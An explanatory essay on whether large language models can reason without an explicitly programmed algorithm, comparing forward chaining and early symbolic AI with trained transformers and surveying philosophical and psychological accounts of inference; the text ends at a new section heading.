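# Can large language models reason without an explicitly programmed reasoning algorithm?

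## Programmed reasoning and trained language models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. People use them to answer questions, write software and work through mathematical problems. Much of this looks like reasoning, which ordinarily means drawing conclusions that follow from given information, often over several steps. Yet nobody wrote a reasoning procedure into these systems. Engineers wrote the programs that train and run the network, and training set the network's parameters. Whether the result counts as reasoning is disputed, and part of the dispute is older than language models. In the first decades of artificial intelligence, most researchers thought machine reasoning meant running a procedure that somebody had written.

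### A reasoning procedure that a person wrote

An explicitly programmed reasoning algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for drawing conclusions that a person wrote out and a machine executes. Forward chaining is among the simplest. It starts from known facts and applies if–then rules until they yield nothing new. Take two facts, p and q, and three rules:

- if p then r
- if r and q then s
- if s then t

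The question is whether t is true. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Put the given facts on a list of known statements.
2. Go through the rules. Wherever all the conditions of a rule were on the list when the round began, and its conclusion was not, add the conclusion.
3. If the round added something, go back to step 2. If it added nothing, stop, and answer yes if t is on the list and no if it isn't.

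| Round | Known at the start | Rule that applies | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, q | if p then r | r |
| 2 | p, q, r | if r and q then s | s |
| 3 | p, q, r, s | if s then t | t |
| 4 | p, q, r, s, t | none | nothing |

In round one the second rule cannot be applied, because q is on the list but r is not. By the end t is on the list, so the answer is yes.

A person wrote the loop, the matching rule (a rule applies when all its conditions are on the list) and the stopping rule (halt when a round adds nothing). The facts and the if–then rules are data, which anyone can replace without changing the program. The letters can stand for anything. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a textbook treatment, uses a knowledge base of this kind to work out whether a lamp is lit from the positions of the switches and the state of the circuit breakers. The computer has no access to what "lit" or "switch"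 means. The textbook's version adds one conclusion at a time instead of working in rounds, which changes the order of the steps but not the final list.

Because the procedure is written down, people can prove things about it before any machine runs it. The textbook first proves that the procedure is sound, meaning that it never adds a statement that does not follow from the given facts and rules. If it did, there would be a first such statement, and in some possible situation all the given facts and rules would hold while that statement was false. The conditions of the rule that added it were already on the list, so they do follow and would be true in that situation. The rule would then have true conditions and a false conclusion, which contradicts the assumption that it holds there.

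The procedure is also complete, meaning that it derives everything that follows from the facts and rules. If everything on the final list were true and everything else were false, every rule would hold, because the procedure would have applied any rule whose conditions were all on the list and added its conclusion. Anything that follows from the facts and rules would then also be true, so it must be on the list. The procedure always halts because it uses each rule at most once.

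A simple shortcut is to answer yes whenever the letter in the question appears as the conclusion of some rule. This gives the right answer to the example above without any chaining. Without the fact q, however, forward chaining adds r and then stops with the answer no, while the shortcut still answers yes. No here means only that the given information does not establish t, which may be true or false. The shortcut is a heuristic, meaning that it gives the right answer on many inputs without following a procedure that is right on all of them. Someone who saw only the answer to the original puzzle could not tell which of the two methods had produced it.

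### Early programs and the symbolic view

In 1955 and 1956, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic, and then the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, in order. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reported that the program proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each and a few only after 15 to 45 minutes.

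The experimenters then varied which theorems the program had in memory. It had proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems available, but it failed when they were erased. When the experimenters restored one of them, Theorem 2.03, the program succeeded after fifteen minutes, with a proof of three steps instead of one. Human students also depend on the order of exercises and benefit from hints, and the experimenters took this similarity as evidence that the program resembled human problem solving.

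The Logic Theorist lacked forward chaining's guarantees: it tried a set of techniques and gave up if they led nowhere. *The Logic Theory Machine*, an early RAND Corporation report on the program, contrasted its heuristic methods with the "systematic algorithms ordinarily employed in computation". The contrast is with exhaustive search, which Newell and colleagues estimated would have needed hundreds or thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes. The Logic Theorist is still an explicitly programmed reasoning algorithm, because people wrote every technique and the order of trying them. A procedure is explicitly programmed if people wrote it, whether or not it always succeeds.

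From the program they drew the general thesis that the proper way to describe problem solving is as a program that specifies what the solver will do in terms of elementary operations. They added that this had nothing directly to do with computers. In their view, a person proving a theorem is also running a program, though they did not claim that anyone had written that program.

Newell and Simon next tried to separate the problem-solving method from the subject matter. Their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, dated 30 December 1958, described the General Problem Solver. This program compared the present state of a problem with the goal, looked for an operation that would reduce the difference, and set a subgoal of meeting the conditions for that operation. Many of its mechanisms came from records of people thinking aloud as they solved problems.

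Newell and Simon made their boldest claim in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), arranges them into expressions, and has processes that create, change and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes that the system can carry out. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence.

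Newell and Simon offered the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim, like the germ theory of disease, that could turn out to be false. Their evidence was the growing number of working programs, the success of symbolic models in psychology, and the lack of any rival account specific enough to test. Philosophers including Hubert Dreyfus objected early, arguing that human skill does not consist in following rules.

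The third piece of evidence, the absence of a rival, has weakened the most, since trained neural networks are now at least a candidate. Their existence alone does not refute the hypothesis, however. A network runs on a digital computer, so at the level of bits it manipulates symbols like any other program. But Newell and Simon meant symbols that designate something, and whether the numbers inside a network do that is a question for research. The hypothesis also does not specify who or what must organise the symbols. Programmers did this in 1976, but the definition does not exclude symbol systems that arise in other ways.

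### How a language model is made

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its fixed vocabulary typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models use some form of the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017.

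Each transformer layer does two things. The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. At every position the layer multiplies the vector by three tables of numbers to get a query, a key and a value. It scores each earlier position (and the position itself) by how well that position's key matches the query, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The second is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

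probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A forward pass is one run from the input to these probabilities. The weights are the numbers in the tables, and large models have billions or more of them.

The weights start out random. Pre-training adjusts them on a very large body of text. The training program runs the network on a passage, looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. At 0.9 it is about 0.1. For every weight w the program then works out how the loss L would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

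w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this produces a base model.

The loss does not measure whether an argument is valid, so a passage with a bad argument trains the network in the same way as a passage with a good one. But a network that can work out what follows from the earlier lines of a correct proof will find the last line easier to predict, so pre-training may reward this ability if the text contains enough good arguments. This is a reason to look for a reasoning procedure in the trained network, but it is not yet evidence that one is there.

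Developers then train the base model further, usually starting with sample answers written by people or other models. For reasoning models they add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and each attempt is scored. In mathematics or programming, an ordinary program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code. Training then makes attempts with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. The score usually depends only on the result, so it does not prescribe the steps in between. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an assessment by an international group of scientists, described improvements in capability as coming increasingly from these later stages, called "post-training".

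Reasoning models learn in this way to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Given the puzzle about t, a model might write that p gives r, that r and q give s, and that s gives t, and then answer "yes". Writing out the steps helps because each token joins the input for the next forward pass. A single pass has a fixed number of layers and so can do only a limited amount of work in sequence, but a model that has written down r can start its next step from r.

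### The programmed part and the trained part

People programmed the architecture (the kinds, number and order of layers), the training loop (with its loss and update rule) and the sampling loop. The sampling loop runs a forward pass, picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the model produces a stop token or the text reaches a length limit.

Like forward chaining, the sampling loop repeats, adds something each time, and stops according to a rule that a person wrote. But it has no matching rule. None of its code concerns facts, conditions or conclusions, and it would run in the same way if the model were writing a recipe. Whatever takes the text from "r" and "q" to "s" happens in the forward passes, through multiplications that people specified, using numbers they did not choose.

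Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that people do not program such models directly, that the models acquire their own strategies in training, and that developers cannot read those strategies off the result. Joshua Batson, a researcher at the company, told VentureBeat in *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* that "inside the model, it's just a bunch of numbers". The Logic Theorist's programmers could not predict its behaviour in detail either, unless someone worked through the program by hand. But they could find the instruction that made it try a given technique, because the program listing contained it, and developers of a language model have no such listing.

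Two things complicate the division between programmed reasoning and trained language models. First, the training text is full of reasoning that people wrote, from geometry proofs to the source code of forward-chaining programs. The machine does not execute an algorithm just because the training text describes it, though the description may well shape what the network learns to do. Second, many deployed systems put a harness around the model, an ordinary program that manages its context, tools and repeated attempts. If the harness lets the model call a theorem prover, the system does contain an explicitly programmed reasoning algorithm, and its successes are not due to the network alone.

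Apart from the harness, the remaining question is what procedure the trained weights carry out. It might be a collection of heuristics like the shortcut above or, at least for some tasks, a learned algorithm. A learned algorithm is a procedure that nobody wrote and that a network carries out because training shaped its weights that way. Deciding between these possibilities requires settling whether reasoning needs a written algorithm, what would count as having an algorithm that nobody wrote, and whether training has produced one.

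## Philosophical arguments on whether reasoning requires a stored rule

### Carroll's regress

On a natural picture of reasoning, the reasoner has rules of inference stored somewhere and consults them at each step. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue that appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1895, raises a difficulty for this picture. The Tortoise dictates two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

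- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B. He does not yet accept that Z follows from them, and he challenges Achilles to make him accept Z by logic alone.

1. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook.
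2. The premises are now A, B and C. Someone could accept all three and still fail to see that Z follows, so Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true.
3. The premises are now A, B, C and D, and the same gap remains. Achilles adds E, and so on.

Months later the notebook is nearly full, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, and Achilles still has not reached Z.

C, which seemed to be the rule that takes a reasoner from A and B to Z, becomes one more premise once it is written in the notebook. The reasoner still has to get from the premises to the conclusion. So a reasoner cannot hold every rule it uses as a further premise. At some point it must draw the conclusion without first consulting a statement that permits the step.

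The same thing happens in code. Suppose someone replaced the loop in the forward-chaining program with a line in the data stating that r is known whenever p is known and "if p then r" is a rule. The program would have a longer data file but would do nothing with it. The loop works because the computer runs it, and the computer needs no statement telling it to do so. A person wrote this loop, but the regress would be the same if evolution or training had produced it, because the argument requires only that some rule operates, wherever it came from.

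Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that the dialogue drew no replies in its author's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. Half a century after its publication, Gilbert Ryle (1945) used it in *Knowing How and Knowing That* to argue against the view that acting intelligently means first considering the right propositions. He imagined a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil can repeat this but still cannot see that the conclusion follows, so he "considers reasons, but he fails to reason." Similarly, a stupid chess player could learn to recite every maxim of the game from a generous opponent and still not see which one applies to the position in front of him.

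Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something, and that people show this knowledge by making valid inferences and catching bad ones, which is a different skill from reciting the rule. On this view, the ability usually comes before the written rule. People made good arguments before Aristotle wrote down their forms, and logicians got their formulas by studying arguments that people were already making.

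Ryle also rejected the suggestion that a skilled reasoner knows the logicians' formulas "implicitly". Some later philosophers have replied that a stored proposition might guide behaviour automatically, with no further intelligent act of applying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that this leaves the stored proposition with nothing to explain. The objection seems wrong for a computer program. Forward chaining applies its stored rules automatically, and they still explain what it does, since deleting "if r and q then s" from the data stops the program from reaching t. The regress shows that stored statements are never enough for reasoning and that a reasoner need not recite its rules, but it is compatible with a mechanism that contains stored rules and acts on them.

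### Three accounts of inference

A person who smells lemons and thinks of her grandmother has gone from one thought to another without inferring anything. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes inference from this kind of association, and they therefore set very different standards for whether a language model can reason.

Boghossian (2014) uses "inference" to mean reasoning with beliefs. He holds that a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this, which he calls the taking condition. For example, someone who infers that the ground is wet from her belief that it rained last night must regard the rain as a reason to think the ground is wet. It isn't enough for the first belief to cause the second. The condition helps explain why we hold people responsible for reasoning badly, since taking premises to support a conclusion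 is something they do.

It is hard to say what taking is. If it is a further belief, that A and B support Z, then it is the statement C from the Tortoise's notebook, and the regress begins again. If it is following a rule, another regress may arise, because applying a general rule to a particular case seems to be itself an inference. Wright (2012), in a reply to Boghossian, examines the regress that comes with treating inference as rule-following and argues for dropping the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects it, arguing that it cannot account for all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they get by inference. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, instead keeps the idea that reasoning reflects the reasoner's own view of her evidence, but rejects the idea that it consists in following rules.

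The taking condition requires the reasoner to do the taking herself, so she doesn't need a designer, and a designer couldn't do it for her. The Logic Theorist's programmers regarded the axioms of *Principia Mathematica* as reasons, but as far as anyone can tell, the program did not. If a language model fails the condition, adding an explicit reasoning procedure would not make it pass.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, set a standard that does not depend on awareness. They describe someone so absorbed in a book that she does not consciously notice the apartment door opening. When she looks up, she believes that her roommate is home. Usually it is the nosy landlord who comes in, but she knows he is abroad. Habit would have suggested the landlord, so she seems to have worked it out without noticing. On their account, a move from one thought to another is an inference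 if it meets three conditions:

1. Both thoughts are made of parts in an arrangement, as sentences are and pictures are not.
2. The system has a rule "built into the architecture", and the two thoughts fit the rule because of how their parts are arranged, whatever they are about.
3. Nothing else intervenes to produce the move.

The second condition excludes rules that work only for particular content, such as a fixed routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". Modus ponens, the rule that takes "p" and "if p then q" to "q", meets the condition because it works for any p and q. The rule does not have to be valid. A mind could have the fallacy of affirming the consequent built in, and would then always infer "p" from "q" and "if p then q".

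Having such a rule also differs from being disposed to behave as if one had it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider a rule built in if it would describe every relevant move in a world without performance errors, which are slips caused by outside interference. A calculator with a faulty display still has a rule for addition, though it often shows the wrong sum. A table listing every sum up to 99 + 99 has no rule for addition, though it gives the right answers in that range. Right and wrong answers alone therefore do not show whether a system has the rule.

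Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use "built into" to describe human minds, which nobody built, and their account leaves the origin of the rule open. The account is harder to apply to a neural network for two reasons. First, "architecture" has two senses. No transformer has modus ponens in the layers that engineers choose, but a rule that training fixed in the weights could belong to the architecture in the psychological sense. Second, performance errors are harder to identify in a network. A program's code specifies what the machine should have done, but a network computes exactly what its weights determine, whether its answer is right or wrong. Calling a wrong answer a performance error therefore requires first showing that the network has a rule it failed to follow. The tests of implementation in the next section are attempts to show that networks have such rules.

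Cameron Buckner's (2019) account of inference requires no stored rule. He looks for the "lowest bounds" of inference, the simplest thing that still counts, and finds it in judgements that the present case is of a familiar type. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) retell his main example in *How LLMs Might Think*. Lions seldom hunt giraffes, because a giraffe's kick can kill, but one population learned that giraffes get stuck in a sandy riverbed and are safe to attack there. A lioness who sees a giraffe in the sand classifies it as prey, though she would leave the same animal alone on firm ground. Buckner counts this as inference and holds that no sharp line separates inference from association. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* also places the two on a continuum, with merely causal transitions at one end and conscious reasoning in language at the other.

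Nobody designed the lioness's judgement, and a trained network is an obvious candidate for the same kind of ability. But inference in Buckner's sense may involve very little logic. A model that answered puzzles by their resemblance to puzzles in its training data might well infer in this sense and still answer that t follows after someone had removed the fact q. Whether models infer in his sense is therefore a separate question from whether they have learned an algorithm for deduction.

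### How people make deductions

Nobody programmed a reasoning algorithm into people either, and most people draw conclusions without ever studying logic. If people reason, then reasoning does not require an explicitly programmed algorithm. Psychologists disagree about what people have instead.

According to mental-logic theories, the mind contains formal rules such as modus ponens and applies them to thoughts with the right structure. These rules need not match those of classical logic, in which anything follows from a contradiction. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who favour a mental logic, point out that people don't seem to reason that way.

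Mental-model theories, which Philip Johnson-Laird developed from the early 1980s, explain reasoning without formal rules of inference. On these theories, people imagine the situations in which the premises would be true and accept a conclusion if it holds in every situation they have thought of. Given "if there is a circle, there is a triangle" and "there is a circle", a person imagines the two shapes together and concludes that there is a triangle. Given the same conditional and "there is no triangle", the person has to think of a situation with neither shape, which comes to mind less readily. This would explain why people find the second problem harder. Building situations and looking for counterexamples is still a procedure, but it does not use modus ponens.

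Some experiments suggest that people deduce without noticing. In a 2012 study that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed participants a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. They then flashed "p" for 50 milliseconds between masking images, too briefly for anyone to see it consciously. Participants then processed "q" more easily, but flashing "q" did not make "p" easier to process. If reading the sentence had merely called both ideas to mind, the effect should have run both ways. An association could run in one direction only, as "mango" suggests "fruit" more strongly than the reverse, but associations normally build up over many pairings, and these participants had only just read the sentence. The experiment supports some process that is sensitive to the form of a conditional, but it does not settle whether that process applies a rule or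 builds a model.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find another unconscious deduction in the psychology of hazing. People who go through an unpleasant initiation tend to like the group more than people who joined a similar group without one. If association explained their attitudes, the bad experience should make them like the group less. The proposed explanation is that they infer the group must be good from two premises: they are not stupid, and they would be stupid to suffer this for a mediocre group. A 1964 experiment supports this explanation, since the effect disappeared among people with lowered self-esteem, who lacked the first premise and so did not reach the conclusion. A good way to test for an inference is to remove one premise and see whether the conclusion disappears too, which researchers can do far more easily with a language model than with a person.

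People's deductions also depend on what the argument is about. Simon Handley and colleagues (2011) gave participants modus ponens arguments, some with absurd conclusions, such as that a feather is heavy. Participants judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. The judgements about logic were faster and more accurate. Conflict between logic and belief hardly affected them, but it slowed and distorted the judgements about belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this to mean that people apply simple logical rules automatically. With harder arguments, belief interferes with judgements about logic, and people accept invalid arguments more often when they already believe the conclusion. In Peter Wason's card task, from the 1960s, participants choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other".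 Most choose wrongly, but many more choose correctly when the rule is about who is old enough to drink beer.

A formal rule applies in the same way whether the subject is vowels or beer, so these results count against the idea that formal rules alone produce human answers. They also limit what critics can conclude from similar failures in language models. If irrelevant content changes a model's answers, something other than a general rule is affecting them, but the same is true of people, and few would conclude from this that people cannot reason.

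### Structure and systematicity

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published an influential argument against neural networks as models of the mind. They began with a property of thought they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Reasoning is systematic too, since a person who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". They explained this by supposing that thoughts have parts in a definite arrangement, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. In the networks of the time, which consisted of nodes and weighted links, activating the nodes for John, Mary and loving did not determine who loves whom. Someone could train a network to handle both sentences, but could just as easily train it to handle only one, so a network's systematicity would be an accident of its training. Fodor and Pylyshyn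 thought that a network with structured representations, and processes that respond to the structure, would just be one way of building a symbol system.

Defenders of neural networks replied that a vector can carry structure without containing a separate piece for each part. Paul Smolensky proposed a way to do this. Give John and Mary the vectors j and m, and give the roles of lover and loved the vectors a and b. Combine each person with a role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other (written ⊗), and add the results:

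"John loves Mary" = j ⊗ a + m ⊗ b
"Mary loves John" = m ⊗ a + j ⊗ b

The two sums differ even though they contain the same people. If a and b are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying the first sum by a gives back j, the person who does the loving. David Chalmers went further in 1990 by training a small network to turn compressed encodings of active sentences into encodings of passive ones without first decoding them into words. The network responded to structure even though it had no separate symbols to move around.

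Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that such a network merely implements a symbol system. They would still be conceding that nobody has to program the system, because their argument is about the form that representations must take, and a symbol system learned in training would satisfy it as well as one that a programmer wrote. Experiments can test whether transformers bind people to roles in some such way, and small trained networks are the best place to look.

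Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, quotes philosophers who in 2002 and 2010 dismissed neural networks as models of human reasoning, one of whom wrote that there were "no remotely plausible connectionist accounts". Rothschild thinks their dismissal is no longer tenable, because networks trained on text draw reasonable conclusions across many subjects, and there is not enough text in the world for them to do so by copying whole answers. This argument rules out copying, but not heuristics that work on many inputs, and it relies on the performance of GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

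But Rothschild gives some of the credit to symbols. Only networks trained on language reason across many subjects, and Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out nearly everything that does not matter, which makes it much easier to predict what comes next. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes about 3.

Chain of thought partly meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirements. "If r and q then s" is a sentence with parts in a definite order, and when a reasoning model writes it in its chain of thought, the sentence becomes part of the input for the next forward pass. The model therefore has structured symbols to work with in its text, even if it has none inside the network. It is still disputed whether the network moves from one line to the next because of the line's structure or because the line resembles lines in the training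 text.

### Next-token prediction and Markov chains

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues from the mathematics of text generation that language models do not reason in the ordinary sense. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens, and the probabilities it assigns to the next token depend only on those tokens. This makes text generation a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. The function that assigns probabilities to each context is called a Markov kernel. Training fits this kernel to the statistics of a body of text but does not make it conform to logic, so Højer concludes that what looks like reasoning reflects regularities in the data.

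Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model approximates logic. The first is about changes to the input that should make no logical difference, such as renaming p and q. A model is transformation-invariant to within ε if every such change t moves its predictions by at most ε:

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no puzzle with "yes" at 0.95 and "no" at 0.05, then gives 0.80 and 0.20 after a renaming. The distance is (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15, so ε is at least 0.15.

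The other measure concerns a rule such as modus ponens. A model is inferentially invariant to within δ if, whenever the rule leads from x to y, it gives y a probability close to one:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

If "yes" is correct in both versions of the puzzle, the lower probability is 0.80 and δ is at least 0.20.

Taken literally, the second definition gives even a perfect reasoner a δ of at least 0.5 when the premises support two different conclusions. For example, both r and s follow by modus ponens from p, q, "if p then r" and "if q then s". Next-token probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so r and s cannot both have a probability above 0.5. The first definition fails when the answer is itself a letter, because renaming the letters should then change the answer. Both measures work well enough for yes-or-no questions, and they are more precise than the loose definitions of reasoning that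 Højer criticises.

A bigger problem with the argument from Markov chains is that it also applies to programs that nobody would call statistical. For example, the state of a forward-chaining program on a computer with limited memory is its list of known facts together with its rules, and its next state depends only on the present one. If it has the rule that p and q imply r, it goes from p and q to p, q and r with probability one. Any deterministic program is a Markov chain in which every probability is zero or one, and on a real computer the number of states is finite. So if being a finite Markov chain ruled out reasoning, theorem provers couldn't reason either. Knowing that a language model has finitely many states also reveals little about it, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 give 10^5000 full contexts, far too many to store in a table.

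Højer's more serious argument is that training does not guarantee sound reasoning. Forward chaining has been proved sound, and its δ is zero on the problems it covers, but no language model has such a proof. A system can still follow a procedure that carries no guarantee, as the Logic Theorist did. People do not meet the standard of invariance either, since psychologists have repeatedly shown that rewording a choice changes what people choose. A model that reproduces regularities in text may also be inferring, because working out what follows from what can make text easier to predict.

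Raphaël Millière and Buckner call this kind of mistake the redescription fallacy. As Gottlieb and colleagues explain it, the fallacy is to deny that a system has a mental capacity because its operations can also be described as linear algebra or next-token prediction. A similar argument would show that people don't reason because their neurons only exchange electrical and chemical signals. Recognizing the fallacy defeats an argument against reasoning in language models, but it gives no reason to think that they do reason.

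Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, come close to inferring that models don't reason because they sample tokens. They describe models as having a stochastic core, meaning that they generate text by sampling from learned probabilities, and as only appearing to reason to an explanation. When a user adds "let's think step by step" and the answers improve, they say that the model is not suddenly deducing anything, and that the prompt has brought out a style of text that goes with correct answers. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the sampling. Floridi and colleagues themselves point out that randomness can depend on the level of description. If a man wears a suit on exactly those days when his morning coin toss comes up heads, his clothes look random to everyone who doesn't see the coin. Similarly, a sampling loop can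 pick at random from probabilities that come from an orderly procedure.

A better argument against model reasoning is that models produce candidate explanations but do not test them. This is a claim about what models do, so evidence can count against it. It applies better to a model that answers immediately than to a reasoning model that writes out a solution, finds a mistake and starts again.

### Rationality and association

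Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang (2024) argue from a different direction that ChatGPT does not think:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

The argument is valid, since nothing can be both rational and not rational. Stoljar and Zhang count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion. They defend the first premise by saying that if something never responds correctly to its evidence, it is better to assume that it is not a thinker. They base the second premise on what models learn from. A model's premises would be beliefs about words, such as which word tends to follow "Paris", and its conclusions would be about the world. Facts about the word "Paris" are not evidence of the city's size.

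Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. They argue that a bad inference is still an inference, since a teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's proof does not conclude that the pupil inferred nothing. Inferring is a kind of thinking, so anything that infers badly thinks. They show that bad inferences count as inferences on all three accounts above. It is less clear that their argument refutes Stoljar and Zhang, who were discussing a system that gets everything wrong. Even if any single inference may be bad, it does not follow that all of a system's inferences could be. If nothing the system did ever fitted the beliefs we attributed to it, we would have little reason to attribute those beliefs to it.

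The second premise looks weaker. It depends on the assumption that a network trained on words can only represent words, which researchers can check by examining the network's internals. The same objection would also apply to programmed reasoners, since the textbook program for the lamp deduces correctly without any access to what "lit" means.

Gottlieb and colleagues propose that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. Their claim is about how one thought leads to another, not about neural networks consisting of links, which is true of any such network and says nothing about how it thinks. They test the claim by asking what can change the transition between thoughts. Reasons can change an inference. A person who learns that bananas are really red, and that she has been the victim of an elaborate prank, stops inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana.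 An association changes only through extinction, in which the two things repeatedly occur apart, or counterconditioning, in which one of them acquires the opposite emotional value. A person who once vomited after eating lutefisk (dried fish soaked in lye) therefore still feels sick at the smell even after learning that someone had poisoned it. Gottlieb and colleagues then examine the ways a language model's behavior can be changed.

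| Intervention | Example | How they classify it |
|---|---|---|
| More pre-training | A model continues "sleep" with "furiously" until training on Wikipedia makes "peacefully" more likely | Extinction |
| Reinforcement learning from human ratings | Low ratings stop a model from answering "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random | Answers to "Where is Paris?" become more varied | Not a direct change to the transition, much like an electrode in the brain |
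| Conversation | A user writes that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a rational intervention |

The last row matters most, because in conversation people give models reasons and the models change their answers. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this does not look much like conditioning. For example, given that x = 1, 2 and 3 go with y = 3, 5 and 7, a model answers that x = 4 goes with 9, apparently by finding the rule y = 2x + 1. But they argue that a reason changes someone's thinking rationally only if it becomes the person's own, which requires the person to believe it. On their account, a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation. They conclude that the model cannot come to believe what the user tells it, so the user's reason cannot become its own.

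The claim that new beliefs require new weights is the weak step. Gottlieb and colleagues start their paper by counting both standing beliefs and passing judgements as thoughts, but this argument covers only standing beliefs. A person can suppose something for the sake of argument, reason from it and forget it within a minute. People with severe amnesia, who form almost no lasting memories, can still follow a short argument while someone explains it. Only the text and the internal vectors that a language model computes from it change during a conversation, and the model's passing judgements, if it has any, may be in those.

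Forward chaining shows the problem more clearly. When the user removes the fact q, the program's answer changes from yes to no, although its code has not changed. The reasoning of Gottlieb and colleagues would imply that the program cannot respond to reasons because its code is fixed. Their view has some support, however, because the model loses the correction about Baltimore when the conversation ends, and the next user gets an answer based on the unchanged weights. A person who found out about the banana prank would still remember it the next day. This difference shows that models don't learn from conversation the way people do, but it doesn't settle whether they make inferences during one.

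The way the test classifies training is also a problem. Suppose training had given a network an exact procedure for modus ponens that worked for any content. Further training could still weaken the procedure, which the test would count as extinction. If conversation does not count as giving reasons, the test would then classify the network's deductions as associations, however they work inside. It would do so because it classifies a system by how it changes rather than by what it does between changes, which is the subject of the dispute.

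### Imitated reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend the opposite conclusion. They accept that language models lack understanding and experience of the world, and make mistakes that common sense would prevent. But reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud, try out a line of thought, go back over their own text and correct it. Kempt and Lavie argue that if reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, it can be purely a matter of behaviour, and a good enough imitation of reasoning is reasoning. Children also learn to reason largely by copying people who already can, long before they can state a principle. Much of what adults understand is likewise knowing how to do something without knowing the principles behind it.

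This view is close to that of Ryle, who also located intelligence in performance. It depends on whether simulating reasoning can produce reasoning. A simulation of addition gives the actual sum, but a simulation of a storm produces no rain. Reasoning seems more like addition, at least when what matters is whether the conclusion follows. But a person can write columns and carried digits that look like addition and still get nonsense, so it matters whether the model reproduces the steps or just their appearance. Kempt and Lavie themselves cite a finding that makes this hard to judge. On some tasks, models did as well with meaningless filler tokens as with written reasoning, but failed without either. The extra computation helped in those cases, but imitating a person thinking aloud apparently did not.

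A purely behavioural definition also counts too many things as reasoning. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each reply. Nobody could build it, because the table would be larger than the universe, but it would behave as if it reasoned while only searching a table. Kempt and Lavie could exclude it with their phrase about one's own intellectual capacity. They would then have to say what happens inside a language model that does not happen inside Block's machine, and they could not learn this from the model's behaviour in conversation.

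## When a network counts as running an algorithm that nobody wrote

### What a system computes and how

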